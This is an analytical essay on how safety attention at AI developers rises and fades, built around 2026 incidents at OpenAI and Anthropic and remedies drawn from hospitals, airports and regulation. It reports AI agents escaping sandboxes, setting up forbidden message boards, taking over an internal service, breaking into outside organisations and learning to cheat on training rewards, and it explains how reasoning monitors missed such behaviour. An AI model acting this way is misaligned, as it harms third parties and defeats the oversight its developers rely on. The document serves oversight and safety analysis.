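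thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Four months is long enough to examine current practice but too short to reveal a slow decline.

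OpenAI's wider monitoring was itself only about three months old in mid-November, too new to show whether it would last.

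## What do the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show about missed warnings?

OpenAI widened its monitoring only after staff had seen several warnings, the earliest about six weeks before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also broken into real organisations during tests, and that nobody had noticed. Neither company monitored its models closely enough during testing. It is much less clear that either had ever monitored them more closely, so the incidents may not be examples of erosion.

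### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI trains and tests new models in sandboxes, and in many of these runs it intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, during evaluations that used hacking tasks to measure how dangerous OpenAI's models were. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) records when staff saw that something was wrong.

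| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The activity continued | 46 days before the break-in |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop | 14 days before |
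| 5 July | An alert after an outage led responders to signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff shut down and rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 19 July | A security alert showed unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the evaluations that day | 6 days after it ended |

The alert on 19 July came too late to prevent the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July.

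The decision on 27 June is the clearest lapse, because the responders had already found the message board and traced it to a particular evaluation. They may have reasoned that a hacking test is bound to look suspicious. Staff reacted much more strongly on 5 July, when they revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had found and reported it to the software's maker. But the leaders in charge that day did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call responders had seen it eight days earlier. This gap between what staff had seen and what leaders knew resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy. The rebuild happened to wipe the board, but agents had set up a new one by 8 July.

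The two accounts OpenAI published on 26 August differ in how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs contributed to the incident.

Dekker's warning about hindsight applies here. Investigators worked backwards from the break-in and picked out the alerts connected to it. If OpenAI's security tools raised hundreds of alerts in those weeks and staff correctly closed nearly all of them, the 27 June alert may not have stood out. Outsiders would need the full list of alerts to judge how unusual that one looked.

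DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The employees said that executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the release on time, and that OpenAI added no security measures. The newspaper saw messages describing the employees' concerns, but its account of what followed comes from the employees, whom it does not name. OpenAI responded that it takes such concerns seriously.

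The whole industry also had a warning in May 2026, when METR published its Frontier Risk Report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had escaped from sandboxes. OpenAI and Anthropic had both supplied models and unpublished information for the report.

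### Which safeguards did not cover the tests

OpenAI deliberately ran the evaluations without some safeguards that the customer versions of its models have: classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. It wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. That is a sensible way to test a model, but it leaves only the sandbox and the people watching it to prevent harm. OpenAI later found that restoring its ordinary product settings could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside their task.

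OpenAI also uses software to read its models' written reasoning and flag signs of cheating or sabotage. This software monitored many major training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but it had never covered the evaluations in which the break-in began. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

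This claim may well be true, but OpenAI tested the monitor after using lessons from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. A monitor adjusted in this way will probably do better on that incident than on the next one. Anthropic ran a similar test on its own new monitors. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But those that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led them to classify its targets as simulated. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside researchers also found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood up to 21 July, and that they had not verified the company's fixes.

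An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's existing tools had alerted staff 14 days and 6 days before the break-in. The new monitor might have given them a more specific warning about the evaluations that led to the break-in, but the lapse on 27 June was in what staff decided to do about an alert they had received.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company started reading transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six hit the same target, so Anthropic counted three incidents, the earliest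 in April.

Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments, had misunderstood each other, and the environments were connected to the internet, so the models did not need to escape from them. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that the environments were not connected. Neither company had noticed, nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach by the end of July.

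Anthropic had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample is likely to miss something this rare. If six runs contain a break-in and a company reviews a random 1% of all its runs, the chance of including at least one of the six is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. To have a 95% chance, the company would have to review about 39% of all runs, and the reviewers would still have to recognise the break-in. Testing each environment's internet connection before the evaluation would have been far easier, because one test covers every run in that environment. Anthropic lists this among the checks that could have prevented the incidents.

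Anthropic's first count of three incidents was too low. In a later assessment, the company explains that its urgent first search for break-ins missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, so the problem had gone unnoticed for about six months, twice as long as Anthropic had first reported. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no other case as serious.

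### Anthropic's effort in the spring

Anthropic also made two large changes that began in April, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). That was about three months before anyone discovered the break-ins, so the changes were not responses to these incidents.

One incident involved training environments, the tasks on which a model practises and earns automatic rewards. A faulty environment can teach a model to cheat, for example by rewarding it for finding the answer instead of solving the problem. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. For about a month it stopped all changes to the environments in use, and it rebuilt its review process. In that time, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, wrong settings and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It put these back into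 use only after fixing them.

The 10% figure doesn't show that standards had fallen, because there is no earlier audit to compare it with. The share of faulty environments might have been the same a year before, when there were fewer environments. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. It doesn't say whether reviewers had become more likely to do this.

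The other change was a company-wide push on security, which took priority over research where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Fewer people probably worked on these areas after that, but a planned return once the work is finished does not count as erosion unless the new protections then lapse because nobody has time to maintain them.

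These changes are the best evidence in either company's record that attention can rise without a public disaster. Anthropic was reacting to problems it had found itself, and to a new model it thought powerful attackers might try to steal. In February, it had also discarded three days of training after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat. But Anthropic says its security work in the spring "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. At least one of the break-ins happened in April, as that work was starting.

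### Drift, missing safeguards or faster models?

A missed warning shows that attention was low at one moment, but not whether it had declined over time. Suppose that in January OpenAI's on-call staff stopped nine in ten evaluations that set off such an alert, but by June they stopped only half. That would be erosion, whereas stopping half all along would not. In both cases, there was a one in two chance that they would let the evaluation continue on 27 June, so that decision doesn't favour either explanation. Only records of earlier alerts could show whether the rate had changed.

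The events at OpenAI look only partly like drift. Staff saw forbidden activity in May and again in June, no visible harm followed, and testing continued, as happens in the normalisation of deviance. The executives' reported answer to the two employees also fits the pressure of a launch schedule. But the break-in came only about six weeks after the first observation, while NASA had years to get used to damaged O-rings. NASA's managers also knew about the damage and formally accepted it, whereas OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board. Responders did not treat it as normal when they found on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service.

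There is better evidence that neither company had built adequate safeguards for its own tests. OpenAI says its monitoring had historically focused on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research. Anthropic says it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. If these accounts are right, the gaps had existed since the companies began such tests, so there was no better practice to erode. Anthropic's records since its first hacking evaluation, in February 2025, could show how much of this testing it had ever monitored.

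A third possibility is that the models became more capable while the procedures stayed the same. A sandbox that contained earlier models may not contain a more capable one, even if staff check it just as carefully. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but its agents found flaws that nobody knew about and used them to get out. Greater capability explains the sandbox's failure better than it explains the decision on 27 June, when staff could see that the agents were doing something nobody had intended. At Anthropic, the internet connection was open all along, and the models used basic methods to break in. Capability may still have mattered there, since an older model in the same environment might have reached the internet without doing any damage.

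Companies also have a reason to prefer this third explanation to admitting that they ignored their staff, because blaming the incident on how capable their models have become also advertises the models. The companies' accounts are the main evidence for all three explanations.

Fast growth can itself erode safety practices when the safety work doesn't keep up, as when the chatbot company gained ten times as many users but no more reviewers. The closest recorded case is Anthropic's vetting of training environments. Anthropic had expanded its tools from a few classifiers to an automated review of every environment, but people still had to judge each one it flagged, and there began to be more faults than they could fix. The share of faults that staff dealt with in time therefore probably fell, although Anthropic gives no figures. Anthropic then stopped making changes until it had rebuilt the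 process.

### What outside reviewers could examine

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 26 June to 13 July, and that nearly all the data they reviewed came from 7 July or later. Their investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies.

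Their report therefore gives no independent account of the team that noticed the internet access in May, the staff who let the evaluation continue in June or the decision to resume testing on 7 July. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's own report also contains essentially nothing about its employees' reasoning. Finding out whether staff had become used to such alerts would require interviewing the people who handled them.

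*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, The Indian Express' reprint of a New York Times article, says that OpenAI dictated the terms. The researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, and the company could remove unpublished information from their report. But the visit was originally planned for two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, and say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

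Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and allows employees to share confidential information. METR could use this access to learn how often Anthropic checked its evaluations in 2025, which would show whether the company's attention had fallen.

### How attention changed afterwards

Both companies reacted strongly once they knew what had happened. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. On 29 July, they found another version still running and shut that down too. OpenAI also paused training, as it had announced by mid-August, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Axios reported on 18 August that a significant number of research projects would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard.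 On 26 August, OpenAI said some research was slowly resuming under the new controls.

Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 31 August, most training had resumed, and so had hacking evaluations inside the company and at outside partners. Some training environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand. Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to new rules, which require them to check that the sandbox is sealed before each evaluation and to monitor the model as it works.

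In August, OpenAI had not yet completed some of its promised improvements. Under repeated "Changes made" headings, its technical report lists several tools that the company was still developing, including one to stop a given type of evaluation everywhere at once. OpenAI was also still working out which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate. The 30-minute rule for pausing work was already in force for the most serious alerts from its new monitors, whereas on 19 July responders had taken about five and a half hours from the alert to begin stopping the evaluations.

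On 20 September, after OpenAI had spent two months tightening its limits on internet access, a model in training got around them again. The 11-day pause that followed ended on 1 October, so the company must have acted almost at once. In May, a team had seen forbidden internet access, but the activity had continued for weeks. Prevention failed both times, but the response was far stronger in September.

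That contrast shows how high attention was two months after a notorious attack, while politicians and journalists were watching. It is weak evidence about a quieter period. The Chicago hospital's surge in hand cleaning was gone after about four months. At OpenAI, four months had passed since the first containment measures by late November 2026. Nothing suggests that an AI company would follow a hospital's timetable, but by then OpenAI's staff had also had time to get used to the new alerts. Apollo Research's team at OpenAI could check whether responders still pause work as promptly as the rule requires.

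If the response weakens, the first sign may be in how staff classify alerts. Suppose the new monitors raise 20 of the most serious alerts a month and 19 are false alarms. Responders have half an hour to judge each one, and every pause delays a colleague's work. Someone who declared every alert false without looking would be right 95% of the time, and every alert would be logged as handled within the limit.

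## What keeps safety practice from fading?

Of the remedies for fading safety practice, planted tests and repeated measurement have the best evidence, though that evidence comes from airports and hospitals. Managers could mix a few staged alerts in with the real ones to catch a responder who dismisses every alert unread. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Nobody has yet shown that stricter release rules, safety arguments with expiry dates or outside audits prevent a decline, and all of them can be reduced to filling in forms.

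### Measuring in bursts

People who never see the harm they prevent may not notice that they have started to skip checks. An organisation can alert them by measuring how often they complete the checks and showing them the results. But staff also get used to being measured and stop cooperating.

In *Effect of intermittent deployment of an electronic monitoring system on hand hygiene*, Pong, Fernie and Holliday (2019) monitored staff intermittently on a rehabilitation ward in Toronto, for three four-week periods in October 2016, April 2017 and October 2017. Staff participation was high at the start of each period, fell during it, and recovered at the start of the next. Counters on the soap and hand rub dispensers showed that use rose significantly each time monitoring began and declined over several weeks after it ended.

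Pong and colleagues acknowledge that hand cleaning is worse during the breaks between monitored periods. Monitoring for four weeks in every 26 covers only about 15% of the time. Suppose the chatbot company's reviewers open 90% of flagged answers in monitored weeks and 60% in the others. Their average over six months is about 65%, but the company would report 90% if it looked only at the monitored weeks. It could avoid this mistake by counting opened answers all year and saving the more detailed measurement for the monitored weeks.

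The study covered one ward and did not compare bursts with continuous monitoring. It also had only three periods, so it can't show whether staff would still respond to a tenth. Continuous monitoring can keep working for longer than the Toronto result might suggest, since Staats and colleagues found that hand cleaning kept rising for 20 months after staff began to wear badges.

Some monitoring systems fail because staff won't use them. *Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system* (Levin, Razon and colleagues, 2019) describes a system of personal bracelets in a Jerusalem intensive care unit, which the hospital eventually removed. Becker's ASC's *Hand washing monitoring systems work* describes an eight-month study in which staff wore their bracelets so rarely that the system captured little data after two months. Human observers still found that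 hand hygiene adherence rose by 1.3 percentage points a month, though their presence may have caused some of the rise.

AI companies can log each review in software, so they don't need bracelets to collect the data. They are more likely to collect it and then not use it. *Changes in Alcohol-Based Handrub Usage Among Hospital Staff* reports that one hospital tracked its hand rub use from 2022 to 2024 but neither analysed the figures nor showed them to staff.

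### Planting test cases

Planted tests are meant to counter the low-prevalence effect by making targets less rare. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. Airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it.

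Suppose the chatbot company adds 12 answers it knows to be harmful to the 400 flagged answers its reviewers read each week. If four of the real answers are harmful, the share of harmful answers rises from 1% to about 4%. If real harmful answers almost disappear, about 3% of the answers reviewers read will still be harmful. At two minutes each, the planted answers add 24 minutes of work a week. The company could also use them to catch a reviewer who approves everything without reading, which it could not do with a log of approvals. Its software would have to make sure no planted answer reached a user.

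In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. To find out whether screeners' scores on these images reflected real skill, they used 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

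This is good evidence that planted images measure how well screeners detect real threats, but it doesn't show that planting the images improves detection. To test that, researchers would need to compare covert test results with and without the planted images.

Individual scores also take time to become reliable. Buser and colleagues found that a screener had to see about 100 planted images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than chance. At the chatbot company, five reviewers sharing 12 planted answers a week would each need about 42 weeks to see 100. Together, they would see 96 in eight weeks, enough to estimate the team's overall catch rate to within about 8 percentage points.

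Planted tests stop working if people can recognise them. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images in which software had planted a weapon, and 34% of the images looked wrong in some way. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no attacker would hide it. When the weapon was among loose items in a tray, 65% of the images looked wrong, compared with 8% when it was in a bag. Screeners may learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons.

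Screeners may also remember the planted images. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average score on these images rose over the four years and eventually passed 90%. Screeners may have improved, or they may have seen the same images too often, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. A rising score could therefore hide a decline in screeners' ability to find real threats. Covert tests with real items guard against this. They also discourage screeners from assuming that a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no planted image.

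Another weakness is that a reviewer who blocks every answer would catch all the planted ones. The airport data had no usable count of false alarms. The chatbot company could count false alarms by also planting harmless answers that look suspicious.

### Letting software do the checking

Even a conscientious reviewer gets tired. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, notes that people who watch for rare targets often get worse at detecting them within 30 minutes. One study of airport screeners found that performance declined after ten minutes when the workload was high. Shorter turns may help, and the screeners in the four-year study usually changed position about every 20 minutes.

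Software doesn't get tired, and it can check far more cases than people can. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. But someone still has to deal with the classifier's failures. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, argues that people are generally ineffective backups to automation because of the kind of complacency investigators found in the Uber crash.

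Protective software can also cause damage. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recounts how a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers on 19 July 2024. Companies therefore need to test changes to a safeguard as carefully as changes to the product it protects.

Planted tests work on software too. The chatbot company could send a known dangerous conversation through its monitor every day. Staff could then discover a fault by the next day, even if real alerts were so rare that years without one would seem normal. The test would cover only the route the conversation took, so a new voice service would need its own test. Passing would also show only that the monitor could recognise that kind of conversation, and attackers will try other kinds.

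Someone still has to look at the test results, but each step takes less work than the one before. Reading the flagged answers takes hours every week, while checking a daily pass or fail result takes seconds.

The company could also make the monitor's test result impossible to ignore. Kroll and colleagues quote a factory safety principle from 1915: if safety depends on a worker doing something, the machine should not run until the worker has done it. Similarly, the chatbot company's software could block every update until the monitor had passed that day's test. A broken monitor would then hold up the engineers, who would notice it and want it fixed. The delays would also give them a reason to remove the rule, so someone outside their team should control it.

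### Requiring proof of safety before each release stage

Barkett and colleagues propose a similar rule for whole releases, which would stop at each stage unless the developer had positive evidence that the next stage was safe. Many staged releases instead move forward unless someone shows that the system is dangerous. Challenger's engineers faced the same burden of proof.

Suppose the chatbot company will expand a release only if fewer than one answer in 1,000 is harmful. By the rule of three, reviewers need to read about 3,000 answers without finding a harmful one to show this with 95% confidence.

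| What reviewers did at this stage | If releases continue by default | If releases stop by default |
|---|---|---|
| Read 3,000 answers, none harmful | Expands | Expands |
| Read 300 answers, none harmful | Expands | Waits |
| Read no answers | Expands | Waits |
| Read 3,000 answers, 30 harmful | Stops | Stops |

If releases continue by default unless someone finds a problem, a product team that neglects the checks loses nothing and may even release sooner. Stopping releases by default until the checks are done counters this production pressure, because neglect then delays the team's own product. It also guards against false confidence from a clean record.

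Reading answers by hand is practical only for fairly common harms. Reading 3,000 answers takes 100 hours. To show that a catastrophic answer occurs less than once in a million, reviewers would have to read about three million, which would take 100,000 hours. For harms this rare, developers need other evidence, such as tests of whether a model is capable of causing them, and people will disagree about how much evidence is enough.

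Barkett and colleagues also propose giving the power to halt a release to people who do not report to the managers trying to ship it. Anyone could submit a safety objection in writing and would get a written reply. They base these proposals on past disasters and have not compared companies that adopted them with companies that did not.

The closest working precedent that Kroll and colleagues describe is site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. Its main tool is an "error budget". A service with a target of 99.9% availability can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up that time, the company can hold back new features until the service is stable again. Executives can usually override the limit, but companies deliberately make doing so burdensome, for example by requiring a written review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues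 attribute the method's success to leaders committing to it in advance, so that engineers don't have to argue the case again before every launch.

A company loses money immediately when its service goes down, but it may not when its chatbot harms a stranger. Kroll and colleagues accept that pressure has to come from outside the company when safety conflicts with its interests.

An independent safety team can also weaken its own tests. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department at Silicon Valley Bank found that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bond holdings. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, as rates rose, the bank sold bonds at a loss. The sale set off a run by depositors, and the bank collapsed.

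Companies may also offer evidence from the wrong system. Boeing argued that a new flight-control feature on the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked on a military tanker, but the MAX's version differed in important ways. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it relied on an earlier model's record to show that a new model was safe.

Appointing an official sceptic may not help much. In experiments that Kroll and colleagues cite, a devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the dissent was only part of a procedure.

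### Safety arguments that expire

People may keep relying on the evidence behind a release decision long after the system has changed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case is meant to stay valid, and why. The reviewers also wanted DeepMind's case to state what model behaviour would invalidate it. Developers are trying to improve some of the abilities the case says the model lacks, such as awareness of its own situation, because those abilities make products more useful.

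In its safety argument, the chatbot company might claim that its filter flags nearly all dangerous answers and that reviewers catch at least 80% of the planted ones. The company could declare the argument valid for six months. The argument would lapse sooner if the company released a new model, added a language or saw the catch rate fall below 80%. If the company did not renew the argument, the chatbot would have to stop answering questions about medicines.

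An expiry date discourages people from treating a past success as permanent proof of safety. Renewal also requires someone to explain why each safeguard exists, which helps when the people who introduced it have left. It gives the company a regular chance to drop checks that no longer matter.

Staff may copy last year's argument and change the date. An outside reviewer could make this harder, but good reviews take time. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months on the DeepMind case, which is roughly four months of full-time work for one person. A developer that needed 12 such reviews a year would need about four full-time reviewers. A large AI company could easily afford that, but it might struggle to find enough qualified people outside the industry.

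Expiry dates for AI safety cases are still a recommendation, and no study shows whether they would keep checks from lapsing. If a company decides whether to renew its own safety case, it will be tempted to grant an extension when the case expires just before an important launch.

### What new laws require

Laws can keep an obligation in place after a company's leaders have lost interest. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to monitor how those systems perform after they go on the market. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

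The start date of the monitoring duty itself is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents as mandatory since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain products that EU safety law already covered. Its separate entry on the amendments mentions a grace period. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including an optional template for companies, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

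This kind of monitoring could reveal that a system has become less accurate, but it might miss a decline in human checking. Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that warns of dangerous drug combinations. The company could measure the tool's accuracy every week without learning that doctors had stopped reading the warnings. To notice this, the company would also have to monitor how doctors respond to the warnings.

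The amended Act requires companies to take measures to help their staff understand AI, but it does not require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding. A company could therefore run a course that taught its staff nothing and still argue that it had complied.

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo annual audits by independent outsiders. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York, which have similar laws, do not require such audits.

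Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden says it covers the developer's obligations under the law and its internal controls, while DLA Piper (2026) says it covers the section on frontier safety frameworks. That section requires a developer to publish a framework, put it into practice and update it every year, and the framework must cover risks from the developer's own use of its models (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the test is whether the developer has "substantially complied".

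Auditors will have a good chance of finding lapses that leave a record. Wilson Sonsini reports that developers must give them all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. Suppose a framework requires staff to respond to serious alerts within 30 minutes, and staff respond late to 5% of these alerts. An auditor who examined 60 of the alerts at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one late response. If the framework required staff only to respond "promptly", the same auditor might find nothing to report.

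Records can also look better than practice, as the Brazilian hospital's perfect checklist forms did. An auditor could see from the log that a responder had closed every alert within 30 minutes, but not whether they had read any of them. Watching the staff might not help either, because they may be more careful when observed. In a São Paulo intensive care unit, *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* found adherence of about 65% when human observers were present and 40% when only the electronic system was recording. To detect such lapses, auditors would need to plant test cases without warning.

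A developer could also pass every audit while promising less each year. The auditor compares the company's practice with its current framework, so a company that dropped a safeguard from the framework would not fail for no longer using it. To notice this, readers would have to compare successive frameworks, as Zhu did. They would also want at least two audits to see whether practice was declining, and the first comparison of audits is unlikely before 2029.

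The public will see only a "high-level summary" of the audit report, which developers must publish within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer still hires the auditor. Barkett and colleagues would prefer evaluators who are not funded by the companies they evaluate.

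Another part of the Illinois law may be better at revealing lapsed practice. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that large developers must let employees report concerns anonymously, give them monthly updates, and send officers and directors a quarterly summary. A responder knows whether colleagues read the alerts they close, even when the log looks perfect. Regular summaries would also make it harder for a warning to stop with one team, as the first sightings of the message board did at OpenAI. These benefits depend on staff trusting that their reports are anonymous and on directors acting on them.

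### Why companies cannot simply install a safety culture

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues think AI developers are mistaken to treat safety as a matter of adding tools, such as better tests, filters or documents. They compare this to the mistake of carmakers, whom Ralph Nader criticised in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* for blaming crashes on drivers. They say engineers often make the same mistake with safety culture, treating it as something a company can install, like an operating system.

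On one account, culture affects which actions people regard as legitimate, such as whether a junior pilot may overrule a senior one. But permission to object isn't enough to prevent an accident. At NASA, engineers were allowed to argue against launching *Challenger*, and the launch went ahead. Managers must also accept beforehand that they will sometimes lose time or money because of an objection.

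Kroll and colleagues warn that documents and audits can become rituals that give an appearance of safety. They say researchers still need to test whether documentation reduces risk. Their own recommendations need the same test, because the evidence for them comes mostly from accounts of disasters and research into organisations with good safety records. They don't measure how much any one change would help.

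Some simple tools work without a change in culture, at least briefly. Grant and Hofmann's signs about patients increased soap use within two weeks. Companies can also copy a tool like the error budget from one another, but not leaders' willingness to delay a launch when the budget runs out.

The chatbot company would face the same choice if its reviewers began to miss half the planted answers. It could give them more time, hire another reviewer or delay the next release. If it only recorded the result, the planted answers would take 24 minutes a week without protecting anyone.
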